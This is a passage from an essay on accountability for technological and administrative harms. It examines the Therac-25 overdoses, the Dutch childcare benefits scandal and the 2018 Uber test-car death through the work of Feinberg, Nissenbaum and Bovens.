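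The hospitals that used the Therac-25 formed a group in 1986. They complained to AECL that they had learned most of what they knew about the accidents from each other. At a meeting in March 1987 they asked for the program's source code and raised the lack of an independent evaluation. AECL's quality assurance manager refused them the code and said that an independent evaluation "might not be possible". He said that two outside experts had already reviewed the software, but that he could not name them. AECL did eventually adopt several of the hardware changes the users wanted.

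The FDA had much more power, though it was slow to get involved. AECL had been able to sell the Therac-25 without FDA approval by showing that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. After the Texas health department reported the Tyler accidents, the FDA declared the machine defective, ordered AECL to notify every purchaser and required a plan of correction. AECL had already told its customers by letter to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts, but the letter did not mention any danger to patients, so the FDA made it write again. The FDA repeatedly sent back the correction plan, asking for a test plan that AECL had failed to supply. After the sixth overdose, it had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. Canada's health authorities did the same.

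All this pressure was on the company and concerned the machine. Lawyers in one of the victims' lawsuits came closest to questioning the man who had written the software. They asked AECL's employees about him under oath, and none could say anything about his education or experience. The parties settled before he had to testify.

### When a harm is someone's fault

Feinberg's analysis of blame, which Nissenbaum adopted, requires more than a faulty act and a harm. Feinberg (2025), in *Коллективная ответственность*, a Russian translation of a paper he gave in 1968, sets out the standard case in which a person is responsible for a harm:

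- They did the harmful thing, or something they did or failed to do contributed substantially to the harm.
- Their conduct was in some way faulty.
- The faulty aspect of their conduct is what led to the harm.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A man whose driving licence expired last week hits a child who has dashed into the road. He caused the injury and was at fault for driving without a valid licence, but the injury would have been the same if he had renewed his licence.

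One person wrote the Therac-25's software, over several years, and left AECL in 1986. His program helped cause the Tyler overdoses and the last one in Yakima, but nobody can say which software errors, if any, caused the other three. Even the flaw behind the Tyler overdoses may not have begun with him, because AECL had borrowed routines for electron treatment from the Therac-20, which employees of a French company had programmed and which contained the same error.

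It is also hard to say whether his conduct was faulty. Nearly all complex programs contain mistakes, and a mistake is not always negligence. Leveson and Turner are more critical of the design, which let several tasks read and change the same information without properly coordinating them. They also found very little documentation. If he should have known not to design the program that way, the design was a fault that led to the harm. The lack of documentation may also have been a fault, and it may have made the error harder to find, but it did not cause the burns in Tyler.

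Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, discovered that the same error blew fuses on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it and edited the settings in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was in danger. The error was therefore lethal on the Therac-25 only because someone had decided to leave those circuits out.

That decision, presumably a manager's, contributed to the Tyler overdoses, and relying on a single safeguard against a lethal beam looks faulty. It looks worse in light of AECL's 1983 safety analysis, which assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any remaining ones from the calculation. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

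AECL's managers were also at fault for having no system for following up reports of accidents. That failure can't have harmed the woman in Marietta, because no accident had happened before hers. It may well have harmed the men in Tyler, since a serious investigation of the earlier injuries might have found the danger before they were treated. The letter to Yakima likewise came too late to have injured the patient it was about, but in it AECL told the hospital, which had good reason to be suspicious, that it could stop looking. A company may therefore have to answer for different patients' injuries because of different faults.

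The Tyler operator was the last person to touch the controls, and without her typing error neither man would have been hurt. But she corrected the error, as the machine allowed her to, and her speed and experience set off the malfunction. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought it virtually impossible to overdose anyone. At another clinic, a therapist counted an average of forty dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the operator had got used to ignoring messages and so failed to notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. This seems too hard on her, since in Tyler the display showed an underdose and nothing in the manuals indicated that these malfunctions could endanger a patient.

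One could argue that the operator should not have pressed the key to proceed when she could neither see nor hear the patient, or that the hospital should not have let her treat him that day. Either fault would explain only the second time the beam struck him, because a working intercom would not have prevented the first.

The supervisor who wrote to Yakima may not have known about the lawsuit in Georgia, and the engineers who went to Tyler may not have known about the letter to Yakima, but AECL's staff collectively knew enough to be alarmed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, Feinberg allowed for cases like this, in which a group is at fault but the fault does not divide among its members. Philosophers who think that only individual people can be morally responsible reject this. They would have to trace the company's fault to particular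 people, such as those who should have made sure that the reports reached someone who would read them together. If companies can be at fault at all, AECL meets Feinberg's conditions more clearly than anyone who worked for it.

People who deny that companies can be blamed may still want AECL to pay. They can draw on Feinberg, who holds that liability can pass from one party to another but guilt cannot. For example, an employer can owe compensation for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong itself.

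### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Cooper and colleagues describe Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, the first of which she called "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to trace which of them caused it, and the person nearest to the accident often did not make the important decisions. She found the problem at four levels. A company may have nobody responsible for every decision about a product. Within the company, separate groups write different parts of the software and add parts written elsewhere. The finished software depends on other software, which may be unreliable, and it runs on hardware that may be at fault.

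The Therac-25 fits some of these levels better than others. Its software had one main author and ran on an operating system written specially for it, so fewer programmers were involved than one might expect. But the software contained routines from two earlier machines, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that some had come from the Therac-20. In Hamilton, AECL blamed the hardware for what was probably a software error.

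When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to establish who caused it, but their number doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Zimmerman's example in which a group pushes a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If blame were a fixed quantity divided among them, each could reduce their share by inviting a friend to help push. Zimmerman concludes that each is fully responsible, while Feinberg would assign responsibility according to what each contributed. Feinberg's approach seems to suit the people at AECL better, because they did different things years apart and none of them meant to hurt anyone. Even so, a manager who dropped a safeguard is not less to blame because a colleague later ignored a complaint.

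If people regard bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", as Nissenbaum put it, then nobody seems to be at fault when one causes harm. She objected that this view excuses sloppy work along with bad luck. The Therac-25 suggests another objection. Leveson and Turner agree that "there is always another software bug", but they see this as a reason to have safeguards that do not depend on software. The more certain AECL could be that the program contained errors, the worse its decision to rely on the program looks.

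Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer. Nissenbaum thought that once we have one explanation for an accident, we tend to look less hard for the human part in it, especially if the computer is doing a job that a responsible person used to do. She compared blaming the computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death, but it can't be to blame because it doesn't intend anything. Similarly, the Therac-25 displayed a low dose while it was delivering an enormous one. The beam had overwhelmed its sensors, which engineers had chosen. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was at the controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

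Unlike the other barriers, ownership without liability can exist even when everyone knows who was at fault. Nissenbaum noticed that software companies claimed ever stronger rights over their products while using licences to disclaim any responsibility for how well they worked. Cooper and colleagues say this separates accountability from blame. AECL is only a partial example, because it was sued and paid settlements. But it claimed proprietary rights over the software's design and would not show users the code, so its ownership helped keep others from finding out what had gone wrong.

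### Her remedies

Nissenbaum wanted the profession to adopt an explicit standard of care, an agreed account of what competent software work involves. This would be the most direct answer to the excuse that bugs are inevitable, because people could then tell errors that careful engineers would have caught from those that even careful engineers miss. Leveson and Turner list basic principles that AECL apparently violated, such as keeping designs simple, testing each part of a program as well as the whole, and designing software to record what it does. If AECL had been bound by such a standard, much of the argument about whether its conduct was faulty would have been unnecessary.

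She also wanted people to keep accountability separate from liability, and the lawsuit shows why. The settlement may have been what the plaintiffs needed, but it came before the programmer could testify and took away the best chance to hear from him. Finally, she recommended strict liability for some kinds of software, to give producers a reason to take care even where nobody could prove fault.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers. Many more hands are involved, because separate teams choose the data, train the model and monitor it, often starting from a model that another company trained for general use. Developers can present errors as a normal feature of statistics rather than as bugs. If a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, they can say they expected it to miss some cancers. They can also blame the computer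 in a new way, by pointing out that the system is performing within its guaranteed error rate or that its results depend partly on chance, although people chose the rate and decided how to use the randomness. Companies that own these systems can refuse outside audits by calling the systems trade secrets, or blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

### Answers that nobody could demand

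Feinberg's conditions make it fairly clear who should have answered for the Therac-25 overdoses. The company should have, if companies can answer for harm. So should the people who decided to rely on software alone and those who should have followed up the first reports. The programmer should have too, if his design fell below what could be expected of him at the time. The operator should have been willing to explain what she did, and she was, but she does not seem to have been to blame.

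Leveson and Turner say that they did not set out to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else, and they warn that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. They are surely right about causes, and engineers may learn more about preventing the next accident if they are not looking for culprits. But when an accident has many causes, several people can each owe an answer for their own part in it, even if none of them was wholly to blame.

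The moral conception of accountability gives nobody the power to make those to blame answer for the harm. Hager asked AECL the right question after the first Tyler overdose. If his account is accurate, he got a false answer and had no way to check it or penalise anyone for it. The FDA could have pressed harder. One of its reviewers wondered in a memo whether AECL had known about the software's problems before the Tyler accidents, and what the agency should do if it had. But the plan the FDA eventually approved covered circuits, software and manuals. A body with the right powers can act without first identifying the guilty individual because, as Bovens points out, it can call the organisation or its head to account instead.

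Nissenbaum would probably reply that more than power was missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her ideal as a "culture of accountability", in which everyone connected with an outcome expects to answer for it, and quotes her view that accountability is "a powerful tool for motivating better practices". A person who expects to explain a decision later has a reason to make it more carefully. If AECL had had such a culture, it might have mentioned Hamilton in its letter to Yakima, and Hager might have had a warning before he treated anyone else.

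The record gives her some support. Regulators can act only on what they hear about, and US government auditors found that the FDA learned of fewer than one in a hundred of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals. Its powers also worked slowly once it knew of a problem. The last patient in Yakima received his overdose more than eight months after the FDA had declared the machine defective.

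But a culture of stepping forward is weakest where people have most to lose by it. AECL kept assuring hospitals that its machine was safe when it had strong reasons to check. In a 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues call stepping forward necessary but insufficient. They want permanent institutions that can identify who should answer and give others the power to make them do so.

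## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and accountability to a forum

When the Dutch tax authority began treating parents as fraudsters, the Netherlands already had permanent institutions of the kind Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues want. Parliament could bring down ministers, judges could overturn the tax authority's decisions, and the country had a national ombudsman, a data protection authority and a free press. Even so, the tax authority's harshest practice lasted until October 2019.

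A committee of Dutch MPs reconstructed the affair in the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), after hearing ministers and senior officials under oath.

### How parents came to owe so much

The Dutch state has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare since 2005. In the early years, the tax authority could check claims only after it had paid them, sometimes up to five years later. Under its "all or nothing" approach, if officials found an error, such as a parent's failure to pay her full share of the childcare bill, they set her allowance at zero and reclaimed everything she had received. A mother who had received €12,000 and was €200 short on her own share would owe €12,000. If officials also thought malice or gross negligence likely, they refused her a personal repayment plan. She then had to repay €500 a month for two years, and if she couldn't, they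 might seize her car or force the sale of her home.

In 2004 the advisory department of the Council of State recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it thought the authority had so many benefits to pay that it should work mechanically, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

In the spring of 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians wanted tougher action. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, and it set up a team to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud. In practice officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents at once, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually.

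A computer model helped choose which applications officials should check. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because one of its indicators used applicants' nationality. But the model only selected applications for checking. People decided to reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small mistake, and they could have done the same to parents whom the model never flagged.

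Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of parents accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, according to its written answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). (The Tweede Kamer is the House of Representatives.)

### The parents had to answer first

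Bovens counts seven elements in his definition of accountability:

1. a relationship with a forum
2. an obligation to answer to it
3. explanation and justification, as opposed to propaganda
4. the actor's own conduct as the subject
5. questions
6. judgement
7. possible consequences (though some writers would leave this one out)

The parents were the first people in the affair to fit this description, with the tax authority as their forum. A mother who claimed the allowance had to account for the childcare she had used and paid for. Officials could ask her for more papers, decide that they were not good enough and take the money back. All of this could happen even if she had done nothing wrong. According to the House of Representatives committee, the accusations against parents were mostly false, and some parents had only made administrative errors. They were accountable in the relational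 sense, but were to blame for nothing or only for minor mistakes.

Even so, the authority was a bad forum. When it stopped allowances en masse, it imposed consequences before it asked questions. It also lost some of the parents' answers. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now in charge of compensating the parents, explained how in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 17 March. Officials who handled cases by hand had kept no central record of the letters they sent and the replies they received. If a parent did not use the standard reply form, or took her papers to an office in person, her answer might never appear in the system. Some parents whom the authority penalised for not responding say they did respond.

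### Who could question the tax authority

Bovens distinguishes five types of forum. Parliaments and, informally, the media are political forums. Courts are legal forums. Ombudsmen, auditors and inspectors are administrative forums, and disciplinary tribunals, such as those for doctors, are professional forums. Interest groups, clients and the general public are social forums, although Bovens doubts that many of them can yet pass judgement or impose consequences.

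Bovens also classifies obligations by why the actor answers to the forum. The obligation is vertical if the forum has formal power over the actor, as a court does, and horizontal if the actor answers voluntarily, perhaps out of a sense of duty to the public. He calls obligations to most ombudsmen and auditors diagonal, because these bodies can enforce very little themselves but report to a minister or parliament that can enforce a great deal.

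The House of Representatives had a vertical relationship with ministers and, through them, with the tax authority. Ministers had to explain themselves to MPs, who could question them, judge them and force them out. Frans Weekers, the state secretary of finance who stepped up the checks in 2013, resigned in early 2014 after a long House debate, but the debate was about a new bank account rule that had delayed people's payments.

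For years the House got no proper explanation, only information about the allowance that was incomplete, inaccurate or late. Weekers told the committee he had not known that officials were stopping allowances en masse, or how readily they accused people of malice, and his successor, Eric Wiebes, said much the same. If that is true, neither could have explained the practice to MPs even if MPs had asked the right question. In November 2020 the committee could finally put witnesses under oath and demand documents, but even then the ministries were slow and sometimes left things out.

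MPs did have some knowledge of the problem, however. The House had dealt with a motion about parents in one such case, known as De Appelbloesem, as early as 2010 or 2011, but the case did not lead to a different approach. Many politicians also demanded that the authority be tougher on fraud.

The administrative courts are a more troubling case because they formally had all seven elements from the start. A parent could appeal, the authority had to defend its decision, and the judges could question its officials and annul its decisions. But the authority went to court looking for precedents that would confirm its approach, and it got them. The Council of State's advisory department had wanted a hardship clause, but its judicial division, which hears these appeals, did not end the all-or-nothing approach until its ruling of 23 October 2019. The committee thought the judges had applied the law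 more ruthlessly than its wording required.

The judges may not always have had all the facts. The committee found that when officials compiled files for court cases and answered MPs, they had supplied information with a particular legal or political result in mind. But that can't fully explain nine years of rulings, which show that a forum can have every power on Bovens's list and still reach the wrong judgement.

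In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose allowances the authority had stopped, and he found its actions disproportionately harsh. He could investigate, ask questions and pass judgement, but he depended on others to impose consequences. Bovens points out that ombudsmen can be very effective without formal powers, but this one had to wait. Menno Snel became state secretary of finance that October. He regarded the 232 families as an isolated case that officials had dealt with or were dealing with, and he told the committee that he only began to doubt this in March 2019.

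The data protection authority had a narrower remit. It could investigate and judge how the tax authority used personal data and, unlike the Ombudsman, could impose fines, so it seems to have had all seven elements within its own field. But it used them late, since its finding about nationality came in 2020 and dealt with a practice that had run for at least two and a half years. It was also not responsible for deciding whether a particular family's debt was fair.

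Journalists could ask questions, judge the answers and cause bad publicity, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but officials had no duty to answer them. People could request documents under freedom of information law, but the law exempts officials' personal policy views, and the committee found that ministries regularly stretched this exemption too far. Journalists later helped bring the parents' treatment to light, but the press had earlier encouraged the campaign against fraud. In 2024, Dutch News reported, a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that MPs and the press had created hype.

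Journalists can make up for their lack of power by getting parliament interested. On 15 June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed an investigation by the newspaper NRC. After speaking to seven people closely involved and seeing internal emails, NRC concluded that the government had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Palmen might have ignored a newspaper, but MPs asked her for a response the next day. She replied on 3 July in another letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), calling NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. A record that a letter was sent does not show whether or how the parent replied. The only way to find out who was a victim would be to assess everybody again, which she refused to do.

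She has a point about the records, although it means that she can't show NRC's figure to be wrong either.

### Many eyes

An organisation may have to answer to several forums that want different information and judge it by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He presents it as a problem for the organisation, which may please one forum and displease another, but in the Dutch affair it was also a problem for the parents. Judges considered whether decisions were lawful, the data protection authority considered the use of data, and the Ombudsman had examined one group of families. MPs had the widest view but relied on ministers for their information.

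Approval by one forum also helped the authority with the others. When the House of Representatives committee asked why nobody had helped the parents sooner, one explanation was that the courts had upheld the practice. An MP who heard this would have had some reason to stop asking. The committee did not accept this or any of the other explanations as an excuse.

### Choosing who should answer

According to the Tweede Kamer's record of its January 2021 debate on the report, Klaas Dijkhoff, an MP from the prime minister's own party, said that an MP would want to know, among other things, who had done this. That was difficult to answer because the Ministry of Social Affairs made the policy on childcare allowance, the tax authority under the Ministry of Finance carried it out, and the committee had concluded that no leading politician or official took responsibility for the whole affair. Bovens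 describes four strategies that a forum can use when so many people and organisations are involved, and the Dutch have tried at least three of them.

The corporate strategy treats the organisation as a single actor, and Dutch civil courts have applied it to the state. In 2023 a court in Almelo ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards one family. An independent examination has since linked the parents' and children's psychological harm to the affair, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to another parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The court thought the state could have foreseen what years of reclaiming the allowance would do to them (Van Arendonk, *Rechter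 oordeelt*, 2026).

But the corporate strategy is not available against the state in criminal law. Bovens notes that the Netherlands accepts criminal liability for local public bodies but not for the organs of the state. Prosecutors therefore cannot charge the state with a crime for what the tax authority did to parents, although the parents can sue it.

Under the hierarchical strategy, the person at the top answers for everyone below. Parliaments usually work this way, and AP reported in December 2020 that the scandal had caused one government minister to quit the year before. The House likewise asked the 2020 committee to look at ministers and the highest-ranking officials, and left the role of lower-ranking officials out of its task. Presenting the committee's report, its chair said that these people had several chances to make other choices and spare parents at least some of the harm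 (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*).

The collective strategy allows a forum to hold any member of an organisation personally accountable for what the whole organisation did, which quickly avoids the problem of many hands. Bovens objects on moral grounds that the strategy does not distinguish between the director who ordered secret accounts, the department head who put up with them and the statistician who only processed data, although they are not equally guilty. He thinks it is suitable only in special circumstances, for example in small bodies that decide together, such as cabinets.

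The entire Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. A parliamentary paper on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's website for official documents, links the resignation to the committee's report and describes what the same ministers, now caretakers, planned to do for the parents. Prime Minister Mark Rutte had sent parliament the cabinet's response on 15 January, along with a decision to pay victims a lump sum quickly (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021).

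A cabinet is the kind of body for which Bovens makes an exception, but his objection still has some force. Weekers had left in 2014. Lodewijk Asscher was not in the cabinet that fell, though he had been minister of social affairs until October 2017 and had received letters from and on behalf of affected parents in 2013 and 2014. Ministers who had never dealt with childcare allowance resigned with the rest. The committee had blamed the cabinet and parliament together for the law's rigidity. The resignation makes sense as a way for the government to accept that it had failed as a body, but it does very little to establish what any one minister had to answer for.

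Bovens prefers the individual strategy for this, in which each person answers in proportion to what they did. A medical tribunal works like this when it establishes how far a particular doctor fell short. The committee came closest to it with the ministers, since it worked out what each had heard and when. Asscher, for example, had approved a project to drive bad childminding agencies out of business, and said he had not realised that it would mostly work through parents' finances. Rutte had chaired a ministerial committee on fraud, and accepted that its emphasis on a hard line might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

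The committee could not do the same for the officials who handled the families' cases, because the House had directed its inquiry elsewhere. Some of those officials may have been following instructions they disliked. But on Feinberg's analysis, an official who accused a mother of malice without properly examining her case would have had something to answer for, because the accusation made her debt much harder to pay.

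### When the parents could ask the questions

For years the parents could object, appeal and write to ministers, but they could not get the authority to explain itself. After the cabinet accepted that it owed them compensation, the state had to account for its own conduct. If the authority had set a parent's allowance at zero because she had not replied to a letter, it now needed a copy of that letter. If it had no copy and she said the letter had never arrived, officials believed her.

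To question the authority properly, a parent also needs to know what it did. Officials can assemble her file, black out parts of it and give it to her or her lawyer. They had supplied 13,547 files by early 2026, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer. Officials often order a file themselves to deal with an objection or a damage claim and then share it, so parents did not request all of these. Files range from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. The average time to produce one fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 in early 2026. About 900 parents were still waiting in March, according to a letter that month from the Ministerie van Financiën.

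A parent can learn from the file whether officials have found a record that the authority accused her of malice or gross negligence. If they have, the file identifies the decision, and she can see the documents. If they haven't, she can ask for another search, but she needs to say which year and benefit she has in mind and why she thinks a record might exist. Oddly, she then has to help the state look for evidence of what it did to her.

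The files also had gaps. Officials could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards, so many people assumed that the older records were missing. In the summer of 2024, the organisation handling the compensation learned of a register of letters sent and replies received, which the benefits service was still using. Palmen has said that the register will not affect decisions already made in parents' favour, but officials may use it when they consider objections.

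Officials contacted 2,376 people who had asked for a more extensive personal file, and 1,207 of them said they no longer needed any information. Others may have wanted a justification that no file could give them. A file may show that an official set a mother's allowance at zero on a certain day without showing why he thought that was fair. Bovens's third element requires a justification as well as the facts.

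The parents have also had trouble with the seventh element. When the compensation organisation misses a deadline, a parent can ask a judge to set a new one, with a penalty payment if the organisation misses that too. By the end of 2025 judges had set 17,937 such deadlines, and the organisation had missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen accepted in her July letter from the Ministerie van Financiën that the system had been unable to help so many people in time and had therefore not complied with the law.

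About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële bekendmakingen. At the first check, officials rejected 14,805 parents who later proved to be victims. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Officials have nearly finished the full assessments, but by June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed for additional damage. The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month in September and needs to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

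Bovens also says that public hearings after a disaster can give victims a platform and make those responsible face them, which may help to bring a terrible period to an end. The second parliamentary inquiry provided a platform, but its hearing did not end the matter for its first witnesses, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, whose children were in foster care when they testified in September 2023. They were still fighting to get the children back when the inquiry reported the following February, and other victims said they welcomed the report but had seen no tangible benefit, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Both daughters had recently come home when EenVandaag visited the family this September for *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The programme also reported that a promised review of the files of all the children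 taken into care was not going ahead for now.

The other forums now hear parents and children more quickly. The Hague court published its judgment about the children on 25 November 2026, and eight days later three MPs questioned the state secretary about it (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Three tests and a criticism

Bovens distinguishes whether an accountability arrangement exists from whether it is any good, and he offers three tests for the second. The democratic test is whether elected representatives can find out what officials are doing and make them change it. The constitutional test is whether the arrangement curbs abuses of power. The learning test is whether it gives officials feedback and a reason to improve in response.

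The democratic test gives a mixed result. The tax authority was partly doing what elected politicians wanted, since they had called for a hard line on fraud. But in late 2013 the cabinet also agreed to tell parliament by letter that honest mistakes were different from fraud and that officials should act proportionately. The authority carried on as before, and the ministers who had agreed the letter had almost no influence over the authority. The politicians' demand for toughness thus affected its conduct much more than their call for proportionality.

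Accountability failed the constitutional test until October 2019 because the courts, which were supposed to be the main protection against this kind of abuse, had approved it.

Officials also had the feedback that the learning test calls for. In August 2013 staff at the Ministry of Social Affairs said that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules, and by late 2014 the tax authority itself had concerns about the all-or-nothing approach. The Ombudsman's report followed in 2017. But officials seem to have had no reason to act on this feedback, and the business case gave managers a reason to do the opposite, because they had to recover their €25 million every year. The second inquiry did not think the lesson had been learned even by 2024. Its report, the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*,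 concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

The affair also suggests a criticism of Bovens's definition of accountability. Its seven elements apply both to a mother who has to justify her childcare bills to a suspicious official and to a minister who has to explain himself to the committee. A definition that covers both seems to leave out whatever makes people want accountability.

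Bovens can reasonably reply that he deliberately left the quality of an arrangement out of his definition of accountability and dealt with it in his three tests. If only good arrangements counted as accountability, we could not say that the courts held the tax authority to account but did it badly, which is a fair description of what happened before 2019. He later distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism.

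The reply is less convincing about the mother. Bovens designed his three tests for governments that answer to the public, and they are mostly about whether the forum is strong enough. In her case the forum was the tax authority, which was strong enough. Its conduct was an abuse of power under the constitutional test, but a milder official who reclaimed €12,000 over a €200 shortfall would also have wronged her. To explain why, we need to ask what she had done to deserve it, which is a question about fault.

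## Three inquiries into a death caused by an Uber test car

After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a federal safety board investigated the death without assigning blame, prosecutors decided whom to charge, and Uber settled with the victim's family. In the Dutch affair, by contrast, the same authority questioned parents, judged them and took their money.

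The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was 49 and homeless. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

### The last six seconds

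The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash mainly from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

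The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. The delay gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. By then, braking within the software's limits could not have prevented the collision, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. When the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

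The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking. Uber set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system on and its sensors working perfectly, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

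### An inquiry that assigns no blame

NTSB investigators interviewed Vasquez and her supervisor, met Uber's representatives and obtained the company's recordings and personnel records. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about a third of the time the car was moving. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

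People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little to address it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

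Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with an operator inside, or to show how they would keep the operator attentive. It still had neither requirement when the NTSB reported in November 2019.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the state's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine.

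The NTSB's findings do not officially assign blame. Under its rules, its investigations have "no adverse parties", and US law bars anyone from using any part of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

The case for such rules is that people who expect to lose money or go to prison because of their answers will say as little as they can. If a company can explain a bad decision without helping the victims' lawyers, it has less reason to hide the decision. Safety investigators also have reason to ask more questions than a court would. A court may stop once it has found the driver negligent, but investigators who want to prevent the next crash also need to know why nobody noticed that she wasn't watching the road.

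Uber's behaviour fits this reasoning. It gave investigators a detailed record of what the sensors had detected and told them how many operators it had caught using their phones. It also changed its software, training and management during the investigation. But Uber had other reasons to cooperate. It had already settled with the family, it wanted to resume testing, and prosecutors cleared it eight months before the NTSB reported.

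Vasquez had more to fear, and her answers were less helpful. The rule about evidence protects a company from damages claims, but it does very little for an employee who might go to prison, because it doesn't cover criminal trials. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge Vasquez when she told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had recorded no such use. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She may have misremembered when she spoke to the NTSB.

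An inquiry that doesn't assign blame can also let wrongdoers avoid answering for what they did. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had made the tests riskier, but it did not name whoever made that decision or ask them to defend it personally. If Herzberg's family had sued, they would have had to prove Uber's failings again from other evidence. Defenders of the NTSB's approach can reply that courts and prosecutors can still assign blame, which is a good reply as long as courts and prosecutors actually do so.

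The NTSB also comes closer to blaming people than its rules suggest. It found that Vasquez had failed to do her job, that Uber's precautions had been inadequate, and that both failures contributed to the death. Those findings largely meet Feinberg's conditions for blame. In an added statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and anticipated that some people would accuse him of blaming the victim.

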